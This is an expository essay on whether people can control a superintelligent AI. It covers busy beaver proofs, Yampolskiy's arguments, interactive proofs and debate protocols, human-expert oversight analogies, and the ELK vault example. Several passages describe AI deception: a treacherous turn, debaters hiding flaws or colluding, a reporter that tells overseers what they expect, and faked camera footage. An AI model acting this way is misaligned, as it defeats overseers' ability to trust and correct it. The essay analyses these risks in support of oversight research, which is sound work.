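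To show how hard containment would be, Alfonseca and colleagues compare it with a puzzle that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The puzzle concerns all the two-symbol Turing machines with a given number of states, each started on a blank tape. Some run forever. Among those that halt, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks on the tape. A related problem is to find the one that runs for the most steps before halting. No procedure can solve either problem for every number of states.

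By 2016, mathematicians had answers only for machines with up to four states. The best five-state machine known at the time, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989, leaves 4,098 marks and halts after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it, so one of them might have halted eventually and beaten the record. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that if we can't work out what such small machines will do, deciding whether a superintelligence can harm people must be even harder.

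The five-state case has since been settled. In the spring of 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof that Marxen and Buntrock's machine holds both records, building on two years of work by an online collaboration. The computer scientist Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, September 2025) gives a readable account of the proof.

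There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. Many are copies of each other under different names, or differ only in instructions they never reach, and removing these duplicates leaves 181,385,789. The collaboration wrote programs called deciders, each of which determines whether the machines in a large family halt. Most deciders find a set of situations that includes every one the machine can get into. If the machine halts in none of them, it must run forever.

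All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed proofs of their own. One of these machines behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop, and no computer could have simulated that many steps one at a time. Alfonseca and colleagues maintain that a harm-checker would have to simulate the program it is checking, but mathematicians did not have to simulate these machines in full to prove that they run forever.

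Yampolskiy reports a similar finding from physics. Some processes are too complicated for anyone to predict in detail without running them, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found that their large-scale behaviour can still be predictable.

The six-state case is a reason not to be too optimistic. Blanchard and colleagues had about 1,214 six-state machines left to settle, including one called Antihydra. It starts with 8. At each step, it multiplies the number by 3/2 if it is even, or triples it, subtracts 1 and halves the result if it is odd. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A statistical estimate puts the chance of this at less than 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million, but nobody can prove that it won't happen. The collaborators predict, partly in jest, that nobody will ever settle the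 six-state case.

The collaborators had to settle every five-state machine, but people who want to control an AI need an answer only about the system they intend to run, and they can choose one that is easier to analyse. They would also accept odds like Antihydra's without a proof. But an AI has billions of adjustable numbers, while a five-state machine has ten instructions, so the success with five states doesn't show that anyone could do the same for an AI.

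The collaborators' method of proof is more encouraging. They wrote a formal proof and used a program called Coq to check every step. The proof runs to nearly 38,000 lines, but a reader who trusts Coq needs to study only the 121 lines that state what it proves. The same method works for proofs that AI systems write.

### Yampolskiy's case against explanation

If nobody can prove in advance that an AI is safe, people might ask it to explain each decision before they act on it. Yampolskiy argues that this must fail for some decisions. His main argument compares a readable, fully accurate explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file so that the original can be recovered exactly.

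Some files cannot be shortened. There are eight strings of three binary digits, such as 010, but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one. If all eight were shortened, at least two would share a shorter version, and nobody could tell which of them it stood for. The same is true at every length. Fewer than one string in 512 can be shortened by ten digits or more. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and simpler than the system itself.

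The counting argument is correct, but it doesn't show that descriptions of an AI's decisions can't be shortened. Most long strings look like random noise, but a trained network isn't random because training makes it reflect patterns in its data. Explaining one decision also requires much less than reproducing the whole network.

Yampolskiy's example of a mortgage application with a hundred facts shows the difference. Suppose for simplicity that the system gives each fact a number of points and refuses anyone whose total is below zero. An applicant's debts and missed payments contribute −70 points, and the other 98 facts can contribute at most +50 together, so the total cannot be higher than −20. The two facts and the limit of +50 therefore explain the refusal completely and accurately. If the other facts could contribute +100, this explanation would be wrong, and Yampolskiy's objection would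 hold. Researchers have to study real systems to find out how often they resemble each case.

He also considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain. Such a system would sometimes pass over the best decision, which he thinks could itself be unsafe. That may be true in medicine, where a slightly worse treatment can lead to deaths. But many banks would surely accept slightly worse predictions if they came with reasons the bank could give a customer or a court.

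Yampolskiy also uses the pigeonhole principle, the rule that if there are more pigeons than holes, some pigeons must share a hole. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have more. A person therefore cannot have a separate mental state for each state of such a mind, and Yampolskiy infers that the person could never fully understand it. But understanding a system doesn't require a separate mental state for each of its states. A long enough row of light switches has more possible settings than a brain has states, yet a person can understand the whole row by knowing that each switch works the lamp above it.

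Yampolskiy also compares decisions to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof in a given system, so Yampolskiy infers that some decisions have no explanation. He admits that the comparison may not preserve the meaning of either. It also fails for any decision that a program has made, because a record of the program's steps is a finite proof that it produced that decision. The record might be far too long to read, and it wouldn't prove that the decision was a good one, but neither problem comes from Gödel's theorem.

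Yampolskiy's idea that each concept requires a minimum intelligence rests partly on test scores. Students who intend to study mathematics average 163 on the quantitative part of an American entrance test, compared with 148 for those who intend to study history. The difference could just as well reflect interest and practice, and it isn't evidence about ideas that nobody has understood.

Yampolskiy also compares people with simple computers. A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot check whether the brackets match in every formula, because a long enough formula can have more open brackets than the machine can count. Yampolskiy thinks people would similarly fail to understand some of a superintelligence's explanations, since we can keep only about seven items in mind at once. But he grants that people could follow them if they had infinite time. People can also keep count of brackets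 on paper, so this is a limit on speed and memory, not cognitive closure.

Controlling a system rarely requires an explanation that is both complete and fully accurate. A regulator who wants to know whether the mortgage system treats men and women differently can change the applicant's sex on a thousand applications, run them again and count how many decisions change. The test is imperfect because other entries can reveal an applicant's sex, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the network. A fuller explanation is more valuable after an accident, when engineers need to find out what went wrong.

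Yampolskiy's most practical warning is that people who get used to accepting answers without explanations would not notice when the answers became wrong or manipulative. This is a serious danger if they have no other way to check the answers.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 by trying the primes in order means ruling out 22 of them before reaching 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. For a 600-digit number, the search can be hopeless for every computer in the world, while a phone can do the multiplication at once.

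Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of problems. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question of length n = 100, a polynomial-time method that takes n³ steps needs a million, whereas an exponential-time method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, although nobody has proved it.

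Some claims don't come with evidence of this kind. A pair of factors shows that a number has factors, but it is often much harder to show that something doesn't exist. A person can still check such claims by asking questions. For example, someone who can't tell two wines apart can test a friend who claims to taste the difference by secretly pouring a glass from one of the bottles, asking which it came from, and repeating. A friend who is bluffing will be right about half the time.

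In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson turned this idea into a mathematical test. It concerns two networks, each made of dots with lines joining some of them. The networks are the same if relabelling the dots of one can turn it into the other. Showing which dot corresponds to which proves that they are the same, but proving that they are different might require ruling out every possible matching. If each network has a hundred dots, there are more than 10¹⁵⁷ matchings.

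A powerful but untrusted prover, which could be an AI, claims that the two networks are different. A much weaker verifier tests the claim as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels on its dots and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which network it came from.

If the networks are different, a sufficiently capable prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are the same, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

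The verifier would catch a lying superintelligence as reliably as any other lying prover, because the shuffled network contains no information about the coin. The verifier can end up almost certain that the networks are different without knowing how they differ. People can therefore sometimes trust an answer from a mind they can't follow. This method depends on keeping the coin's result secret, so a system that had hacked the verifier's computer could cheat.

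### What IP = PSPACE means

The network test is an interactive proof. The class IP contains every yes-or-no problem for which a verifier with polynomial time and random choices can check a claim in this way. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true answer, and no prover, however powerful, may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes hard problems, such as working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly. In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that IP and PSPACE are the same class. So even if solving one of these problems would take longer than the age of the universe, a verifier with modest resources could check the answer by questioning a prover that had solved it.

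The proof turns a claim into a statement about polynomials, which are expressions such as x² + 3x. Two different polynomials whose highest power is 10 can have the same value for at most ten values of x. If a prover falsely claims that two such polynomials are identical, and the verifier compares them at a value of x chosen at random from a billion possibilities, the chance of missing the false claim is at most 1 in 100 million. The full method uses many such tests to reduce an enormous calculation to one that the verifier can do alone.

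The theorem has two conditions that matter for AI. The prover may need more computing power than any machine will ever have, and the verifier must be able to write the question as a formula, because the proof works by turning that formula into polynomials. Some researchers are trying to relax both conditions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends interactive proofs with a single, efficient prover to computations that consult an outside source, such as a person's judgement. According to a later paper by Li and colleagues, the method in *How to Avoid Debate* works only if the computation tolerates a small share of wrong answers from the source or the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern.

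### Debate between AI systems

Using two provers is another way to apply the idea to questions that people have to judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, with each rewarded for winning. They hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Yampolskiy is surprised that anyone would expose people to competing explanations, given how well an advanced AI might manipulate them.

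Counting primes shows why this might be true. Suppose an AI called Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Her opponent, Bob, asks her to split the total between the two halves of the range. She might say there are 15 primes up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first number is right, so Bob challenges the second, and Alice has to split that range too. At each split, at least one of her numbers must be false for them to add up to the total she claimed. After at most seven splits they reach a single number, perhaps 91, which Alice has to claim is prime. The judge works out that 91 = 7 × 13, and Alice loses. For a range up to a trillion, they would need only about 40 splits.

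Irving and colleagues use the same classes of problems to describe what debate could achieve. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program and give both debaters unlimited computing power. The judge can solve problems in P without help, and problems in NP if one AI can offer evidence. Each further reply allows harder problems, and debate covers all of PSPACE when the number of replies can grow with the length of the question. The researchers call these results "analogies only" because real judges are people and real AI systems have limited computing power.

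The judge also has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes down every step of a calculation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a calculation with a million elementary steps, the judge needs to read 20 binary digits to find the step and three more to check it. But this assumes that Bob can always find a mistake if there is one.

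### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can exploit that assumption. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem. In her example, a number is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters know it isn't prime, because a fast test called Miller–Rabin can show this without finding its factors. One debater, Alice, nevertheless claims that it is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers that might be factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor.

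At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to find a factor himself to know which one, and no known method could do that in a reasonable time. If he picks a range at random, he will probably choose one where Alice's claim is true, and she will win. Obfuscated arguments had also turned up in experiments with debate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now only gives the probability that each is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick one probability to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the disputed claim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge.

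Suppose Alice divides her argument into four claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 25% chance of being false. Alice can do no better than pick one at random. That claim is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by 25 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way again, his next estimate is off by only about 6 points, and after five rounds by about 0.1. Alice's reward depends on how wrong Bob is, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw where even she can't find it.

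Bob's estimates can take a lot of computation. In the proof, the work he may need to do includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims Alice makes at each stage. This factor is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide her argument into only a few claims at a time.

The protocol also rejects some good arguments to avoid accepting false answers, just as the rule that refuses every program without a proof of safety rejects some safe programs. Alice can be sure of winning with an honest argument only if it is stable, meaning that small errors in its parts can't overturn the conclusion. If 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, the argument that most studies support the drug is stable, because at least 10 of those 40 must be wrong before the majority disappears. An argument with a hundred steps that all have to be right is unstable, because a single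 mistake destroys it.

Proofs about how to check AI also need to be checked. The main theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error, which came from the definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version includes them as authors. Nobody had verified the theorem with a proof-checking program like Coq.

The same three researchers later simplified the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which lets Bob object if Alice's argument depends too much on a few of its parts. If she says 50 out of 99 papers support her, one bad paper would reverse the majority, so she loses immediately. If she says two-thirds support her, Bob picks one of those papers at random. If a majority doesn't actually support her, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a paper she has lied about.

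When the argument has three levels, that chance falls to 1 in 64. But if Bob repeats the debate 300 times, a lie has less than a 1% chance of going undetected, whereas checking every part of the argument would mean examining 99³, or about 970,000, claims. Unlike the earlier protocol, which works on average over many questions, this one works for each individual question.

Li and colleagues also prove that, for arguments of this kind, no protocol can do much better if it can only ask human judges questions and receive answers. Shamir's theorem avoids that limit because the verifier knows the formula behind the question. To do the same with people, one would have to "read the code" of human judgement, which Li and colleagues think implausible. Finding out how well debate works with real judges requires experiments.

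### Questions without a precise answer

All these results, discouraging and hopeful, require a question with a definite answer, such as whether two networks are the same. Alfonseca and colleagues assume an exact definition of harm, and in HaltHarm the harmful step is a separate, named procedure. In debate, a person answers the last small question, but the theory treats that answer as correct. If the judges share a mistaken belief, even a perfectly honest debate can confirm it.

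The question "Is this good for us?" is imprecise because it leaves open who counts as "us", how far ahead to look, and how to weigh a benefit to some people against a loss to others. People can replace it with a precise question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure by at least ten points within twelve weeks, and an AI might help them check the answer. But they would still have to decide whether the improvement was worth the side effects.

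Alfonseca and colleagues end their paper with a W. W. Jacobs story that the mathematician Norbert Wiener used to illustrate the danger of machines that take instructions literally. A man wishes for £200 on a magic monkey's paw and receives exactly that sum as compensation for his son's death. A checker that tested only whether he would get the money would have approved the wish.

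## How people judge and control experts who know more than they do

Patients choose between surgeons, ask for second opinions and sometimes sue, even though most couldn't follow the medical reasoning and they don't ask for a mathematical proof that an operation will do more good than harm. People might be able to control a superintelligence in the same way, without sharing its knowledge. That depends on how well they recognise expertise greater than their own, and on whether the checks on human experts would also work on an AI.

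### Recognising a better answer

Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write faulty sentences and fail to notice the errors. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that for many skills, the knowledge people need to do something well is the same knowledge they need to judge whether they, or anyone else, did it well. The psychologists tested this idea in four studies of Cornell University students.

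In one study, 45 students answered 20 logic questions. The lowest-scoring quarter did better than about 12% of the group on average, but estimated that they had done better than 62%. They thought they had answered an average of 14.2 questions correctly, but had actually averaged 9.6. Students who were poor at grammar, or at recognising which jokes professional comedians found funny, overrated themselves in much the same way.

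The second part of the grammar study comes closer to the position of people overseeing an AI. Four to six weeks after 84 students had taken a 20-question test, Kruger and Dunning invited back 17 from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top. Each marked five tests that other students had completed. The low scorers' marks were off by about 3.5 questions per test, compared with about 1.8 for the high scorers. The correlation between the marks and the true scores averaged 0.37 for the low scorers and 0.66 for the high scorers, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the marks rise exactly in step with the scores.

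The students then looked at their own tests again. The low scorers had just read better answers than their own but didn't lower their estimates of how well they had done. The high scorers raised their estimates of their rank because they saw that other students had done worse than expected.

Dunning later argued that people are worse at spotting those who know more than they do than at spotting those who know less. He called this the Cassandra quandary, after the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. Suppose a student gets 12 of 20 questions right on a test, then marks other students' tests using their own answers as the key. The student would give a perfect test only 12 marks, because they would treat the other eight answers as mistakes, but would give all 20 marks to a test with the same errors as their own.

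However, people can recognize superior knowledge to some extent. Even the marks that low scorers gave had some relation to the true scores, though these people judged the tests only by reading them, without being told which answers were right. By contrast, a patient who can't follow a doctor's reasoning can still notice whether the pain goes away.

### How much of the effect is statistical

Fortune (2023) set out a common objection to the best-known part of these findings. On any test, people in the bottom quarter do better than 12.5% of the group on average, and people in the top quarter do better than 87.5%. In the logic study, the lowest scorers guessed that they had beaten 62% of the others and the highest scorers guessed 68%, so the guesses hardly varied with ability. If every student had guessed 65%, the bottom quarter would have overestimated themselves by 52.5 percentage points and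 the top quarter would have underestimated themselves by 22.5 points. The familiar pattern would appear even though no student had more insight than any other.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection and replied that a purely statistical effect would produce errors of similar size at both ends, whereas the low scorers' errors were nearly four times as large as the high scorers'. This reply is weak because, as the example above shows, if everyone tends to think they are above average, the errors will be larger at the bottom than at the top even if the least skilled are no worse at judging themselves than anyone else.

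Their last study, in which 140 students tried ten logic problems, provides better evidence. Each problem gave four cards and a rule, and the students had to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The cards might show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule might be that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right answer is to turn over A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. The lowest-scoring quarter solved 0.3 problems on average but thought they had solved 5.5.

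Kruger and Dunning then gave half of the students, chosen at random, a short lesson in solving such problems. Low scorers who had the lesson lowered their estimates of their original scores from 5.3 to 1.0. Those who did an unrelated task raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The statistical objection can't explain this difference, because both groups had done equally badly on the same test.

The objection doesn't affect the marking exercise either, since it compared the marks students gave other people with those people's true scores and didn't depend on how the students ranked themselves. The exercise involved only 36 people, so its exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the two studies support the claim that people who know less about a subject are worse at judging answers to questions about it, and that teaching can help. But teaching can help an AI's overseers only with knowledge they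 can learn in the time they have.

Kruger and Dunning accept that people often know their limits. Few people believe they could beat Michael Jordan at basketball, translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. People overrate themselves only when they know enough to produce an answer that looks right to them. If an AI presented a design for a fusion reactor, most people would realise they couldn't judge it. The AI might mislead them more easily about the economy, bringing up children or managing a company, because almost everyone has opinions on those subjects.

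### Services whose quality buyers cannot judge

People who realise they need an expert still have to decide which one to trust. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. If a garage replaces a car's gearbox and the car runs again, the driver still doesn't know whether a cheap new seal would have been enough. Much medical treatment is similar, since a patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it.

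The seller of a credence good can cheat by doing more work than the buyer needs, by doing too little, or by charging for work that nobody did. The economists Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter (2011) studied what prevents this in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, an experiment with 936 participants. Each buyer had either a minor or a major problem, and only the seller could tell which. The expensive treatment solved both kinds of problem, while the cheap one solved only minor ones. The economists compared markets with and without four protections:

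- Liability required sellers to provide a treatment that solved the problem.
- Verifiability meant that sellers could charge only for the treatment they had actually provided.
- Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition let buyers choose between several sellers.

In theory, either liability or verifiability should be enough to get buyers the right treatment. Under liability alone, sellers can't do too little, and they have no reason to do too much, because they can charge for the expensive treatment without providing it. Verifiability works through prices. If a minor repair costs a garage £20 and a major one £60, and the garage charges £50 and £90, it makes £30 either way and gains nothing by lying about which repair the car needs.

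In practice, liability greatly increased the combined gains of buyers and sellers, while verifiability had at best a minor effect. Liability prevented inadequate treatment, but sellers could still overcharge. Verifiability prevented sellers from billing for work they hadn't done, but they could still provide too little treatment. Letting sellers build a reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased the number of sales, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient.

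Verifiability in this sense resembles a complete record of an AI's actions. People reading the record might still not know whether those actions were necessary or sufficient. The experiment is a reason to hold somebody liable for the result as well. But liability worked so well in the experiment partly because the rules enforced it automatically. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to notice that a treatment has failed and then prove whose fault it was, which is difficult when the harm appears slowly or has several possible causes.

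### Controlling an agent without understanding it

Economists use the term "principal–agent problem" for the difficulty of getting an agent, such as a lawyer or a manager, to act in the interest of the principal who relies on them. The agent often knows more than the principal and wants different things. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who describes controlling AI as a superintelligence version of this problem. The comparison is encouraging because people have found partial solutions to the human version.

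A hospital can compare the death rate of a surgeon's patients with that of similar patients treated by colleagues, and patients can sue. A company board that can't follow its finance director's calculations can hire auditors. Ministers usually know less about epidemics than their scientific advisers do, but they can consult several advisers and replace those who prove unreliable. Voters, who may know even less, can dismiss the ministers. These methods rely on results, other experts or penalties, so the people using them don't have to understand the expert's reasoning.

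Yampolskiy sets a stricter standard for control in *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), a Future of Life Institute interview with Lucas Perry. He argues that people have meaningful control only if they understand what is happening, why, and what is likely to happen next. Most boards and patients couldn't meet that standard. But a board that sees the company losing money can still replace the chief executive without knowing exactly what he did wrong.

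In the same interview, Yampolskiy argues that such arrangements work between people because their abilities differ only slightly. He says a gap of five IQ points is no great problem, but a huge gap would be. But surgeons already know far more about surgery than their patients do. Patients can cope with that gap because other surgeons know as much as their own. If an AI knew more than every human expert, patients and governments would have no equally knowledgeable person to turn to.

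People could still judge an AI by its track record, but track records have limits too. If a system completes n tasks without a failure, people can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n, or 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 tasks. But this calculation assumes that future tasks will be like past ones. An accountant who plans to steal may work honestly for years until he gets access to a large account. Writers on AI call the equivalent a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. A good record on small tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a system will behave when it could gain much more by misbehaving.

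### Which checks on human experts could work on AI

Relying on human experts is safer partly because there are many of them. Doctors who trained in different places tend to make different mistakes. If three doctors are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong in only 2.8% of cases. Three identical copies of an AI with the same error rate would all make the same mistakes, so their majority would still be wrong 10% of the time. Systems from different companies would provide better second opinions, though they might share errors if they learned from the same texts. People who consulted several AI advisers would therefore have to make sure the advisers differed.

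Human experts of equal skill can also check each other. One accountant can detect another's fraud because both know how accounts work. Only another AI could check a superintelligence this way. Yampolskiy thinks this leads to an endless regress, because whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent, and people would first need to control that controller. But shareholders benefit from auditors they don't fully control, as long as the auditors have more to gain from reporting a fraud than from hiding it. Debate between AI systems relies on the same incentive, and would fail if the systems could gain more by colluding, or if one became so capable that it no longer had an equal.

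Perry raises a related proposal in which each system helps people oversee a slightly more capable one. Yampolskiy welcomes the research but warns that every extra system adds opportunities for error. If each of ten steps had a 99% chance of working, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about 90% of the time. People could improve the odds by testing each step thoroughly before adding the next, if they weren't rushed.

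Shared motives may protect people even more than supervision does. Most doctors don't want to kill their patients, even when nobody is watching. They also drink the same water and depend on the same economy as everyone else, so they would suffer from many of the disasters they might cause. An AI might not have any of these motives.

However, designers can try to choose an AI's goals, which patients can't do with their doctors. Tobias Baumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, therefore considers AI easier to deal with than a human agent in this respect. This would be a great advantage if designers could confirm that a system had acquired the goals they intended. If they can't, they might trust it more than they would trust a stranger, despite having less reason to.

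Speed is harder to deal with. A finance director robbing a company may need months, which gives the auditors a chance to notice. Yampolskiy points out that a system making a billion decisions a minute would be certain to fail on its first day, even if it were very reliable. At one error per billion decisions, it would make 1,440 errors a day. Most might be harmless, but no committee could review every decision before it took effect.

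People could instead make the system wait for approval of its most important decisions, much as banks hold unusually large payments. They would need to know in advance which decisions are important. Waiting would also slow the system, which companies with faster competitors would be reluctant to accept.

Punishment works on human experts because they value their money and freedom. An AI can't go to prison, and the threat of being switched off would influence only a system whose aims also gave it a reason to resist being switched off. The companies that build and run AI systems care about fines and damages, so the law could still encourage them to be careful. But this deterrent weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it owns, whether a disaster kills a thousand people or a million.

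Whether people can dismiss an agent depends on who is stronger, not on what the agent wants. A board can remove a brilliant chief executive because the courts and the police would enforce its decision, and no executive can overpower them. One of Gans's conditions for a control problem is that the AI has more power than the person who switched it on. An AI that only gives advice and has no money or equipment of its own would be easier to dismiss than most executives. If an AI became stronger than the police and the army, people could not dismiss it this way, however well they understood it.

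### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Most of these arrangements guard against an expert who is dishonest or careless. Yampolskiy argues that people would face a dilemma even with an AI that meant well, because they would have to choose between being safe and being in charge. He imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!", and describes four ways in which the car might respond:

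- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It takes the passenger to the gym, because it believes that a workout would do them good.

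*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the same four kinds of control but calls aligned control "intention-based control". It leaves out explicit and delegated control because both have serious problems, and focuses on the two in between, where developers have to balance safety against control.

Yampolskiy thinks explicit control is unsafe because people give careless, ambiguous and sometimes malicious orders. He also offers a proof that explicit control is impossible. An AI ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whatever it does, so he concludes that it is uncontrolled. This shows only that no system can follow every order a person could give. A soldier given the same order would probably ask what the officer meant, and that wouldn't mean the officer had lost control of the army. An AI that ignored contradictory orders and stopped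 when told to would still be under control for any practical purpose.

At the other extreme, delegated control leaves people with no say. Yampolskiy adds that it would also be unsafe, because a superintelligent adviser must have values that differ from ours, or otherwise its advice wouldn't be very useful. But he confuses values with knowledge. A doctor can want exactly what the patient wants, such as a knee that doesn't hurt, and still be useful because she knows how to treat it.

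Yampolskiy has a stronger case against an idea Yudkowsky once proposed, that an AI should do what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wished to be. Yampolskiy replies that these improved people could be so unlike us that the AI would be serving somebody else. A person who objected to the AI's plans could be told that their improved self approved, and would have no way to check.

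Implicit and aligned control lie between the extremes, and Yampolskiy argues that each gives up some safety or some control without guaranteeing either. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a shorter version of the argument published in Daily Philosophy, he says that a more capable AI is better able to keep us safe but also acts more independently, which creates a danger of hostile action. He concludes that humanity can be "protected or respected, but not both".

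A system with better judgement can protect people from their own mistakes, such as stopping on a motorway. But people also need protection from the system's mistakes and from any bad aims it has. Giving up command makes people safer from their own mistakes but can make them less safe from the system, because nobody would be able to intervene. Whether people are safer keeping command therefore depends on whose mistakes are more dangerous.

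The conflict is still real when a person and a better-informed system disagree. Suppose the person answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the system answers 99% correctly, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the system will be right about 92% of the time. If the system improves to 99.99%, it will be right in about 99.9% of disagreements. The person would then be wrong almost every time they overruled it, and after a few hundred such mistakes they might stop overruling it.

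People could still have good reasons to keep the power to overrule an AI that knows more than they do. Stopping a car unnecessarily wastes a few minutes, but being unable to stop a faulty one could be fatal. *Position* (2026), a paper on why AI safety requires effective controllability, distinguishes a system's default behaviour from people's authority to change it. Training a system to behave well affects its default behaviour, while controllability means that people can still stop, redirect or restrict the system when that behaviour is unsafe or disputed. The paper acknowledges that this may make systems less useful, for example through unnecessary interventions.

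With both features, Yampolskiy's car could normally choose the safest place to stop, but the passenger could always use an emergency brake. Medicine has a similar arrangement. In many countries a competent adult can refuse a life-saving operation, even if every doctor recommends it. Most patients accept good advice, so the right to refuse rarely makes them less safe. The arrangement is harder to extend to decisions that affect millions of people, because they may disagree about when to intervene.

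Yampolskiy also compares humanity's choice to the position of babies, whose parents are far more capable and usually look after them well, but remain in charge. When Perry suggests that people could have a similar relationship with AI, Yampolskiy replies that they would have given up control even if the AI treated them kindly. He is right about babies, because they can't choose new parents the way patients can choose new doctors.

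Elsewhere in the Future of Life Institute interview, Yampolskiy says humanity is in control if it can undo any changes that happen. This standard is more useful than full understanding, and people could meet it for many decisions they don't understand. A city that lets an AI time its traffic lights can restore the old timings the next morning if the queues get longer. But a government that follows an AI's advice to release genetically modified mosquitoes may never be able to get them all back.

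## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger AI systems

If an AI recommended releasing mosquitoes that could never be recaptured, a government might first ask the AI what it expected to happen. The answer would help only if the AI reported what it really predicted, and officials might be unable to tell whether it had. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem using the example of an imaginary vault. Other researchers have run experiments to test how well people, or weaker AI systems standing in for them, can judge the answers of a system that knows more.

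### The diamond in the vault

In the example, an AI protects a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each one, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge those only by the video. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake, or that makes the camera show a false picture, may look as good as one that stops a thief. Training the AI on people's judgements would then reward both equally.

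To predict the false picture correctly, the AI must have worked out that somebody would tamper with the camera. It therefore has the information people need, and they can easily understand that the diamond is gone. If they could get an honest answer about whether it was still there, they could reject the plan without knowing how the theft worked.

Christiano and colleagues accept that extra cameras would help, but they expect a sufficiently clever plan to fool those too. They would rather train a "reporter", an added part of the AI that answers questions using what the AI has already worked out. People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as clumsy thefts visible on the video.

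Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the AI knows into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answer unless a theft is too clever for people to notice.

If people mislabel some training examples, training favours the human simulator. Suppose they label 1,000 videos and get 10 wrong. The direct translator matches 990 of their labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000 because it makes the same mistakes.

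In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center, which had released the report, called the problem "currently unsolved in the worst case". For every training method it had thought of, the center could describe a case in which the AI would give a bad answer despite knowing better. It said such cases might or might not come up in practice. As with the perfect harm-checker, people may not need a method that works in every imaginable case, so it is worth seeing how methods do in actual tests.

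### Creating a gap on purpose

Researchers have no superintelligence to experiment on, so they create a smaller gap between the judge and the AI. They might let an AI read a story that the judge can't see, or have a small AI model judge a larger one. They know the right answers, so they can count how often the judge is correct.

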